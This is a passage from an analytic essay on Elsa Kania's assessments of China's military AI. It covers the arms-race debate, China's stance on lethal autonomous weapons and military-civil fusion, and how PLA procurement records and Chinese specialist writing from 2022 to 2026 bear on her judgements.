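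Her point about techniques is a good reason not to count AI as one would count warheads. Commercial cooperation is a weaker argument against an arms race, because two militaries can compete while their countries' companies collaborate. Kania recognized that military-civil fusion made some of this cooperation risky, and she still believed that the United States, China and Russia were competing over military AI.

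In an early 2019 essay for the Hoover Institution, Kania called "arms race" "inadequate and incomplete" and instead described a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make a rival feel less safe and respond in kind. The Pentagon had begun the Third Offset partly because it feared Chinese and Russian progress. The PLA then studied the American strategy and stepped up its own efforts. Civilian policy followed a similar pattern. AlphaGo and early American planning for AI added to Beijing's fear of falling behind, and China published the AIDP in 2017. American alarm at Chinese progress fed calls for the national AI initiative that Washington launched in February 2019.

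AI makes the dilemma worse because outsiders cannot easily see what it adds to a weapon. Satellite photographs may show a new missile or ship, but not better software inside an old one. Each side may therefore overestimate the other and spend more. Kania's own work could encourage such an overreaction. In 2017 she had urged the US military to recognize the PLA as a "true peer competitor", based on evidence she called somewhat speculative.

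Kania remained worried after changing her vocabulary. She thought that rivalry might lead both militaries to compromise on safety and that a new round of arms racing could still begin. Scharre similarly argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* that competition in military AI did not meet the definition of an arms race but could still lead states to cut corners on testing. The subtitle of Gady's (2020) interview with Kania for The Diplomat, *Elsa B. Kania on Artificial Intelligence and Great Power Competition*, called the AI arms race a "fallacy". That is a stronger claim than she made in the Hoover essay, where she still took the risk of an arms race seriously.

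Kania also allowed that AI might make some crises safer. If it improved China's early warning of a nuclear attack, Chinese leaders might be more confident that they could respond in time. That benefit depends on accurate warnings, because a country that trusts its sensors enough to launch quickly has less time to discover a false alarm. Later that year, in *Emerging Technologies, Emerging Challenges*, Kania (2019) gave a longer, though still initial, assessment of how new technologies might change the PLA's nuclear command and communications while China's nuclear posture was also changing.

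Allen's *Understanding China's AI Strategy*, which CNAS published in February 2019, gave a different picture of Chinese opinion. Allen had attended meetings in China and spoken to officials, some of whom feared an AI arms race and the accidents it might cause. Fu Ying, a senior Chinese diplomat and legislator, had called for international cooperation against the dangers of AI. But Allen reported that Zeng Yi, an executive at the state arms company Norinco, expected autonomous weapons to be commonplace by 2025.

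Kania's 2017 report drew mainly on what officers wrote for other Chinese readers, and such articles tend to focus on opportunities. Allen heard more from people whose work included talking to foreigners. They may have been sincere, but they also had a reason to encourage American restraint. The two accounts are compatible, since a government can fear an arms race and still not want to lose it. By 2019 Kania was citing Chinese worries too. Her Hoover Institution essay mentioned a warning from Zhu Qichao, a professor at the National University of Defense Technology, that AI would bring greater speed and more potential for error. She also cited a Chinese white paper's description of AI as a "double-edged sword".

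### China's position on autonomous weapons

On 13 April 2018, Chinese diplomats told a United Nations meeting on lethal autonomous weapons that China wanted to negotiate a ban on fully autonomous ones. Campaigners counted China among 26 countries in favour of a ban, while the United States, Russia, Israel, France and the United Kingdom rejected one. But the Chinese delegation stressed that it meant a ban on using such weapons, which would leave countries free to develop them. On the same day, the PLA Air Force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms.

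Kania (2018), in *China’s Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, compared the announcement with the position paper China had submitted a few days earlier. The paper attributed five characteristics to these weapons:

- They are lethal.
- No human intervenes or exercises control at any point in the task.
- Nobody can stop them once they have started.
- They kill and maim regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
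- They learn from their surroundings and can expand their abilities beyond human expectations.

Few militaries would want a weapon that fits this description. Kania pointed out that the description excludes any weapon that has an off switch or can distinguish soldiers from civilians. A drone that found, chose and attacked targets without human approval could therefore remain legal if its operators could call it back. The PLA's 2011 dictionary definition of an intelligent weapon is much broader and would cover such a drone.

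China had also become less specific about the law. In December 2016 its diplomats had supported a binding agreement modelled on the ban on blinding lasers. The April 2018 paper asked only for full consideration of how existing legal norms applied, and warned against anything that might impede AI development.

Kania suspected that China wanted to put pressure on the United States, where public opinion counts for more, while keeping its own options open. The narrow definition and the limit to use are strong evidence that China was protecting its freedom to build these weapons, but weaker evidence that it planned to embarrass Washington. Diplomats and officers may have had different priorities, and Kania allowed for a gap between the two. The countries that rejected a ban were also avoiding constraints, and had offered even less than China.

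Foreign Policy reported in April 2022 that China still wanted to ban only autonomous weapons that nobody could recall and that killed indiscriminately. The Lieber Institute's legal analysis *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* notes that a weapon can have substantial autonomy and still comply with China's approach if humans have some "appropriate" involvement, but that it then becomes harder to decide which commander is responsible when the weapon breaks the laws of war.

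The 2018 article also clarified Kania's view of human control. In the summary of *Battlefield Singularity*, she had suggested that the PLA might be more willing than the United States to take humans out of the loop. Now she thought it unlikely that the PLA would send fully autonomous "killer robots" into battle, because the technology was too brittle and an institution that hesitated to trust its own junior officers would want to be sure it could control its machines. She still thought the PLA had fewer objections to a human supervising a weapon without approving each action. This position is more careful and better fits her evidence about the PLA's command culture.

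### A more cautious account of the PLA

Jeffrey Ding, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, questioned the kind of evidence *Battlefield Singularity* relied on. In *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (March 2018), he argued that Chinese writing on AI and military revolution was largely abstract and speculative. If he was right, a researcher could read much of it without learning what the PLA would buy or how it would fight.

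Kania had already conceded much of this in 2017, when she wrote that the PLA was still in the "early stages of speculation and experimentation" and noted its "perhaps irrational enthusiasm" for AI. She also explained in a footnote that she did not use "the PLA" to imply that its leaders shared one view. These caveats show that she did not mistake speculation for settled policy, but they don't justify the predictions she based on that speculation. Anyone who read only the summary would also have missed the footnote.

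Xi also backed intelligentization, telling the Party Congress in October 2017, a month before Kania's report came out, that China should accelerate "the development of military intelligentization". In her essay for the Hoover Institution, Kania treated his words as official approval and thought the concept could become a guiding principle of military modernization. That makes it harder to dismiss the officers' articles as a passing fashion. But it isn't clear from Xi's phrase what an intelligentized force would look like, and Kania wrote that it was too soon to judge whether the PLA could overtake the United States.

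The Hoover essay also corrected her earlier work in less obvious ways. In 2017 she had quoted Robert Work's prediction that authoritarian governments would prefer fully automated systems. She now noted that PLA scholars had "in fact" emphasized human intelligence and wanted better training for the people who would work with machines. Others in the PLA expected humans to move from "in the loop" to "on the loop" and eventually outside it. She also improved a translation from her 2017 summary of the Joint Staff Department's article, changing "planning deduction", one of the uses of AI it listed, to "military war-gaming".

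In June 2019, Kania testified again to the congressional commission she had addressed in February 2017. Her earlier testimony was mainly about drones, while this one covered Chinese military innovation in AI as a whole. Xi's endorsement gave her stronger grounds for treating that innovation as a priority for the PLA.

There was still little evidence about the weapons themselves. In *“AI Weapons” in Chinese Military Innovation*, a paper for Brookings, Kania (2020) found that the weapons China described or advertised as "autonomous" or "intelligentized" had so far built on its existing strengths in drones and missiles. She said it was difficult to judge how sophisticated they were. These weapons fell far short of the "changing paradigms" of 2017, since better guidance improves a missile without creating a new kind of war. She also warned that the PLA, seeking an advantage, might rush unsafe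 or untested weapons into service.

In 2021 Kania returned to the ideas behind these weapons in "Artificial intelligence in China's revolution in military affairs", published in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*. She wrote that her understanding of intelligentized warfare had evolved. The article placed AI within the PLA's longer effort to keep up with and benefit from changes in military technology. She still believed that the PLA hoped to overtake the American military and that its leaders expected a new form of war. But the longer history makes intelligentization look more like the continuation of informatization that Wang Kebin had described in 2015 than a sudden break that began with AlphaGo.

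Her view of military-civil fusion changed more clearly. In 2017 she had thought it could give China a structural advantage, though she listed many obstacles. By 2020 American officials were speaking as if the policy already worked, and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said that Chinese law required companies to share technology with the military. Kania and Lorand Laskai challenged such claims in *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy*, which CNAS published in January 2021. They argued that fusion was still largely an aspiration, and that Chinese leaders were pursuing it because the barriers between civilian companies and the arms industry remained high. They also argued that Chinese leaders had borrowed ideas from the United States. On this view, American officials needed evidence that a particular company worked with the PLA before they treated its technology as the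 PLA's.

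## Her reading against the evidence, 2022 to 2026

Kania based her early studies mostly on what Chinese officers published and Chinese companies advertised. Researchers have since collected thousands of PLA purchasing documents and read what Chinese specialists tell one another about the shortcomings of AI. This evidence bears on five of her judgements: that helping commanders make decisions is a priority for the PLA, that the PLA may accept less human control than the United States, that military-civil fusion gives China an advantage, that the United States would not keep a decisive lead in AI, and that the PLA could develop its own way of using AI in war.

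### Kania's views in 2023 and 2025

Kania returned to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission on 13 April 2023 to testify about military-civil fusion (*April 13 2023 Hearing Transcript*, 2023). She thought the PLA had kept exceeding expectations, though it remained untested in war, and that the American advantage in fields such as AI was "neither assured nor unassailable". She also worried about research like her own, because China was restricting foreign access to CNKI, its main database of academic articles. She feared that a shortage of information would make misperceptions worse.

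By July 2025 her account of military AI had become more practical. In *China's Military Bet on the Future*, Minnich (2025) interviewed her for the Asia-Pacific Center for Security Studies, a US Defense Department institute. She expected some of the earliest benefits in intelligence, where AI can process large amounts of data and so shorten the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. In Minnich's summary, the PLA was also testing tools that plan operations, match weapons to targets and suggest courses of action.

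Kania thought the PLA had made real progress in joint command. Its theatre commands, regional headquarters that direct several services together, existed only in wartime until the 2016 reforms made them permanent, and she called them "quite functional". But the PLA still had trouble training officers to work across the services, and old divisions between its organizations persisted. She also thought that Xi's control of major decisions could become a bottleneck in a fast-moving crisis.

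She was most confident about drones, where she suggested that "the balance may be tilting in China's favor" because Chinese factories can produce so many. Elsewhere she warned that open sources contained both hype and real progress. That warning applies to parts of the interview, which mentions Chinese companies' advertisements for satellites that process images in orbit.

### Decision support

The best test of Kania's first judgement is *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026). The three CSET researchers collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. In each, the PLA described something it wanted and invited companies to bid. The researchers used a language model to help find and translate the requests, then read many themselves to pick out those about command, intelligence, communications and targeting.

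The PLA was trying to buy decision aids for every level. One request was for software to predict how certain types of events would develop, another for help planning a response to "major international and domestic events". A third sought a system that could control more than 80 airborne craft at once over more than 200 miles. Probasco and colleagues connect such requests to the sentence in the State Council's 2017 AIDP about command and "military deduction", which Kania read as planning and war-gaming.

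These requests support her judgement that decision support is a priority. They don't show that it is the top priority, because the researchers did not count requests by task and also found many for detecting ships and submarines. They also don't show that the PLA is unusual, since the United States' Maven Smart System and Ukraine's Delta both help commanders make sense of battlefield data.

It is much less clear whether the PLA has working systems. Many of the projects had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were experiments and prototypes. Probasco and colleagues had no information about how well the systems performed. They also left out references to individual requests, which are sensitive and no longer online, and asked readers with questions to contact them. Readers must therefore take a good deal on trust, as with some of Kania's claims in 2017.

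Some Chinese specialists doubt that the PLA has the data these systems need. Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, read 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 about AI and warfare, and focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles. People affiliated with the PLA wrote 20 of the 59, engineers and researchers in the defence industry wrote 16, and academics at civilian universities wrote 12. Writers from the Dalian Naval Academy complained that the military still kept some data on paper and seldom digitized it. Others pointed out that China had not fought a war for more than four decades and that exercises were a poor substitute for combat data. They also complained about unreliable communications, inferior sensors and a lack of common standards for building and testing AI.

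Kania had listed the shortage of data as an obstacle in 2017, so these complaints add detail to her caveats rather than contradict her. They do not measure how weak the PLA is. Bresnick acknowledges that the authors may not know about secret work and may censor themselves. Engineers who describe a problem in a journal may also be arguing for money to solve it.

Stokes (2024), a senior fellow at CNAS, testified to the same commission in *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*. He also found little public information about AI systems in PLA service. He expected the PLA to use AI first for cyber operations against an enemy's command networks, where the technology is fairly mature, and then to control drones, allocate munitions and plan battles. He thought it would hesitate longest to use AI for strategic and political decisions.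 This sequence is closer to the modest uses Kania described in 2025 than to the machine-speed war of her 2017 title.

### Human control

Kania had already softened her second judgement by 2018, when she expected the PLA to accept human supervision without human approval of each action.

Many of the authors Bresnick read would be uneasy about even that. They worried that soldiers could not explain, predict or reliably control AI systems, and that mistakes could kill civilians, hit friendly forces or escalate a war. One article warned against using poorly understood algorithms in nuclear command or in early warning, where Kania had seen a possible benefit.

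Bresnick presents these doubts as a correction to American accounts that portray the PLA as untroubled by such risks. They show that Chinese specialists discuss the dangers openly, but such worries are probably less common than his collection suggests. He searched for AI paired with "weapon", but also with "deterrence", "nuclear weapons" and "strategic stability", and articles on those last three subjects tend to be about danger.

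Other evidence also suggests caution. Takshashila Institution's *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?* (2026) describes a continuing debate in which the PLA scholar Wang Ronghui argues that winning depends on human initiative and creativity, even if cooperation with machines makes an army more efficient. Stokes told the commission in 2024 that AI did not appear to give any of the PLA's lethal weapons meaningful autonomy. He also noted that China's leaders insist on tight political control, above all of nuclear weapons.

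The pressure towards autonomy comes largely from unreliable communications. Jamming can cut the link between a drone and its operator, and radio signals travel badly under water. A drone that loses contact must stop, return or act by itself, so some of the writers Bresnick studied wanted more autonomy. CSET's *Harnessed Lightning*, a 2021 study of 343 PLA equipment contracts, also suggested that the PLA might put partly or fully autonomous AI on its platforms to make up for vulnerable networks. Commanders could therefore have less human control than they would prefer. Any military that expects jamming, including the American one, faces the same problem.

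Some PLA writing goes further. The Washington Times (2026) reported on a text by the Chinese military author Chai Shan, which the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute had translated. Chai expects uncrewed aircraft to fight in clusters controlled by AI systems that make decisions and manage the force. The institute thought the text had "the imprimatur of orthodoxy", which gives it more weight than Chen Hanghui's article on the singularity. Chai's text is still a forecast of air warfare, not a rule for units today.

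New hardware isn't conclusive evidence either. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* describes a military parade in September 2025 that included ground, air and underwater drones, as well as autonomous combat aircraft meant to fly beside piloted jets. As Stokes pointed out about drones in general, we can infer little about how much a machine decides for itself from the fact that it has no crew.

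China's public position is of limited help. Stokes described China's policy on lethal autonomous weapons as ambiguous enough to let it build them later. In *China's military mouthpiece said AI-driven warfare was at a "turning point"*, Loosley (2026) circulated a South China Morning Post headline about China warning the United States against letting AI "determine life and death" in battle. Such a warning is easy for Beijing to make and does not bind the PLA.

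The evidence is not enough to confirm or refute this judgement. It counts against the idea that Chinese specialists are indifferent to losing control, and against an early handover of strategic decisions to machines. But Kania was comparing the PLA with the American military, and China reveals too little about its rules for anyone to compare the two weapon by weapon.

### Companies and universities

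In her 2023 testimony, Kania was less hopeful about military-civil fusion than she had been in 2017, but less sceptical than in the 2021 account she wrote with Laskai. She called fusion a "critical enabler" of China's rise as a military power but expected it to fall short of the integration the Party wanted. She thought progress was faster in new industries than in traditional arms manufacturing.

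Her figures showed that the policy was still far from its goal. About 1,000 private companies held a certificate for weapons research and production in 2016, and Chinese experts estimated that only 2 per cent of private high-technology companies were working on defence projects in 2019, mostly in support roles. Local governments had announced funds worth tens of billions of RMB, but she cautioned that they might not have invested all the money. She thought Beijing could force companies to hand over technology, as Americans feared, but not as a routine method. Its policies relied mainly on incentives.

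More recently, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, examined 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. Of the 1,560 organizations that won at least one contract, they studied the 338 that won two or more. Nearly three-quarters of these were "nontraditional vendors", which they define as companies that report no state ownership. These companies won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned companies or research institutions. Two-thirds of the nontraditional vendors were founded after 2010.

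State companies and institutes with old military ties remained the biggest individual suppliers, making up 11 of the top 15. CETC, the company behind the drone swarms Kania described in 2017, was among the leaders. The contracts were also small. The 2,090 notices that gave a value averaged about $256,000 and totaled $535.5 million. McFaul and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have informal ties to the state even if they do not report state ownership.

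Civilian universities also took part. OODA Loop's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*, which reproduces part of a Wall Street Journal report, counts 14 public defence contracts for AI-related systems at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in 2023 and 2024. One was for a maritime "kill web", a network that connects many sensors and weapons so they can share targets.

The PLA also awarded more AI-related contracts, going from 1,039 between May and December 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024, an increase of about 20 per cent (the CSET study gives 16). This is good evidence that the PLA can reach beyond its traditional suppliers. But McFaul and colleagues could not tell whether fusion policy was responsible. China's technology industry had grown enormously, and the PLA might have turned to it without the policy.

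Barriers also remain. Many of the requests in Probasco's collection were open only to companies at least three years old. Not all were, since the PLA also asked for models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company founded in 2023. Another witness at the April 2023 hearing told the commission that, for most major weapons, the PLA still had only one company capable of leading the work.

The newer evidence therefore supports Kania's view that fusion, or something like it, was giving the PLA more suppliers. It does not show whether China has an advantage over the United States, which also has technology companies and programmes for bringing them into defence. Nor do software contracts show that the PLA has become a better army.

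### The American lead

Kania did not say when America's decisive lead in AI would end, so American companies' continued lead does not prove her wrong.

In February 2026, Probasco and colleagues wrote that China trailed the United States in developing the most advanced models but was competitive in large language models and a leader in facial recognition. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S. China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) compared a broader range of technologies and described the two countries as "neck-and-neck", with the leader depending on the technology. China's clearest advantages in that comparison were in batteries and electric vehicles, which are weak evidence of its strength in military AI.

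Chips are a Chinese weakness. The PLA asked for advanced processors designed by the American companies Nvidia and AMD, and for language models, including DeepSeek's, that Chinese developers had trained on American hardware. The requests don't show what the PLA received, but they fit Kania's 2017 view that export controls were most likely to work on hardware. CSET's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (2026) uses PLA procurement documents to argue for such controls.

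A country can lead in models without leading in military AI, however. A somewhat older model that officers trust and use every day may be more useful than a better one that remains in a laboratory, and Probasco and colleagues warn that American companies' success does not guarantee that the US military will adopt AI faster. Most of the Chinese experts in Bresnick's study believed that the United States was ahead in military AI, while some American officials feared that China was. Kania's account of a security dilemma would predict such fears on both sides, but they are poor evidence of which country is ahead.

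On balance, the evidence supports the cautious part of her forecast, that China would become a close competitor. It does not show whether the American lead is still "decisive", because that depends on how much difference AI would make in a war between the two countries, which nobody has been able to observe.

### A Chinese way of fighting with AI

Kania's last judgement was that the PLA might work out its own ideas for using AI in war, perhaps before the Americans did. In 2024, seven years after Xi endorsed intelligentization, Bresnick wrote that the PLA had issued no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare and that its definitions remained deliberately vague.

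*Codifying intelligentized warfare* (Mayer, 2025) argues that the change had already happened. The 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, from China's National Defense University, treats intelligentized warfare as the dominant form of future conflict, and Mayer considers this a decisive turn in PLA doctrine. The disagreement is partly about what counts as doctrine, since a university textbook shows what senior officers learn but is not an order to units on how to fight. Mayer's evidence shows that the idea has become orthodox, which is compatible with Bresnick's point that the PLA has not officially explained how intelligentized warfare would work.

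The PLA does have a more definite concept, which it calls multi-domain precision warfare. The Pentagon's 2024 report on the Chinese military described it as the PLA's "core operational concept", according to Probasco and colleagues. As Stokes explains it, American forces depend on networks that connect their ships, aircraft and satellites. China would attack weak points in those networks, such as communications links and supply systems, instead of trying to destroy American forces one by one. AI would do much of the work of finding those points during a battle, because people can't process that much information in time.

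This is the best support for Kania's judgement, because the concept gives AI a specific role and targets a specific feature of American forces. But the concept is not entirely new, since it resembles the PLA's older "trump card" approach, and it is not purely Chinese either. Probasco and colleagues cite a *National Defense* magazine article that calls it China's version of JADC2, the Pentagon's plan to connect sensors and weapons across all its services.

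AI is also part of a longer modernization in China's plans. In 2020 the Party set a goal for 2027 of speeding up the "integrated development of mechanization, informatization, and intelligentization", and the 2021 five-year plan used the same language. Stokes takes this to mean that the PLA is pursuing all three at once, which fits Wang Kebin's view that intelligentization is part of a programme already under way. In *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, the RAND researchers Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) also stress that integrating AI into the force is the key to the PLA's goals.

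PLA writers remain enthusiastic about what AI could do. Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, reviewed more than 370 articles in *PLA Daily* and found high expectations for battlefield awareness, decision-making, unmanned weapons and psychological operations, along with warnings about biased data and malfunctions. The PLA would need exercises, training and equipment to turn these expectations into a routine way of fighting. Stokes considers this harder than the PLA's earlier modernization, because the PLA could often copy foreign weapons then but would now have to invent both the technology and the methods.

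In April 2026 the PLA was still learning from other countries' wars. Liu's *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military* reported a *PLA Daily* commentary on the American and Israeli campaign against Iran. The commentary called the campaign the first war in which a military had used AI throughout the cycle of operations, and urged the PLA to adopt the technology faster. Kania's judgement therefore has partial support. The PLA has a concept that gives AI a central role, but its own newspaper credited the United States and Israel with fighting that way first.
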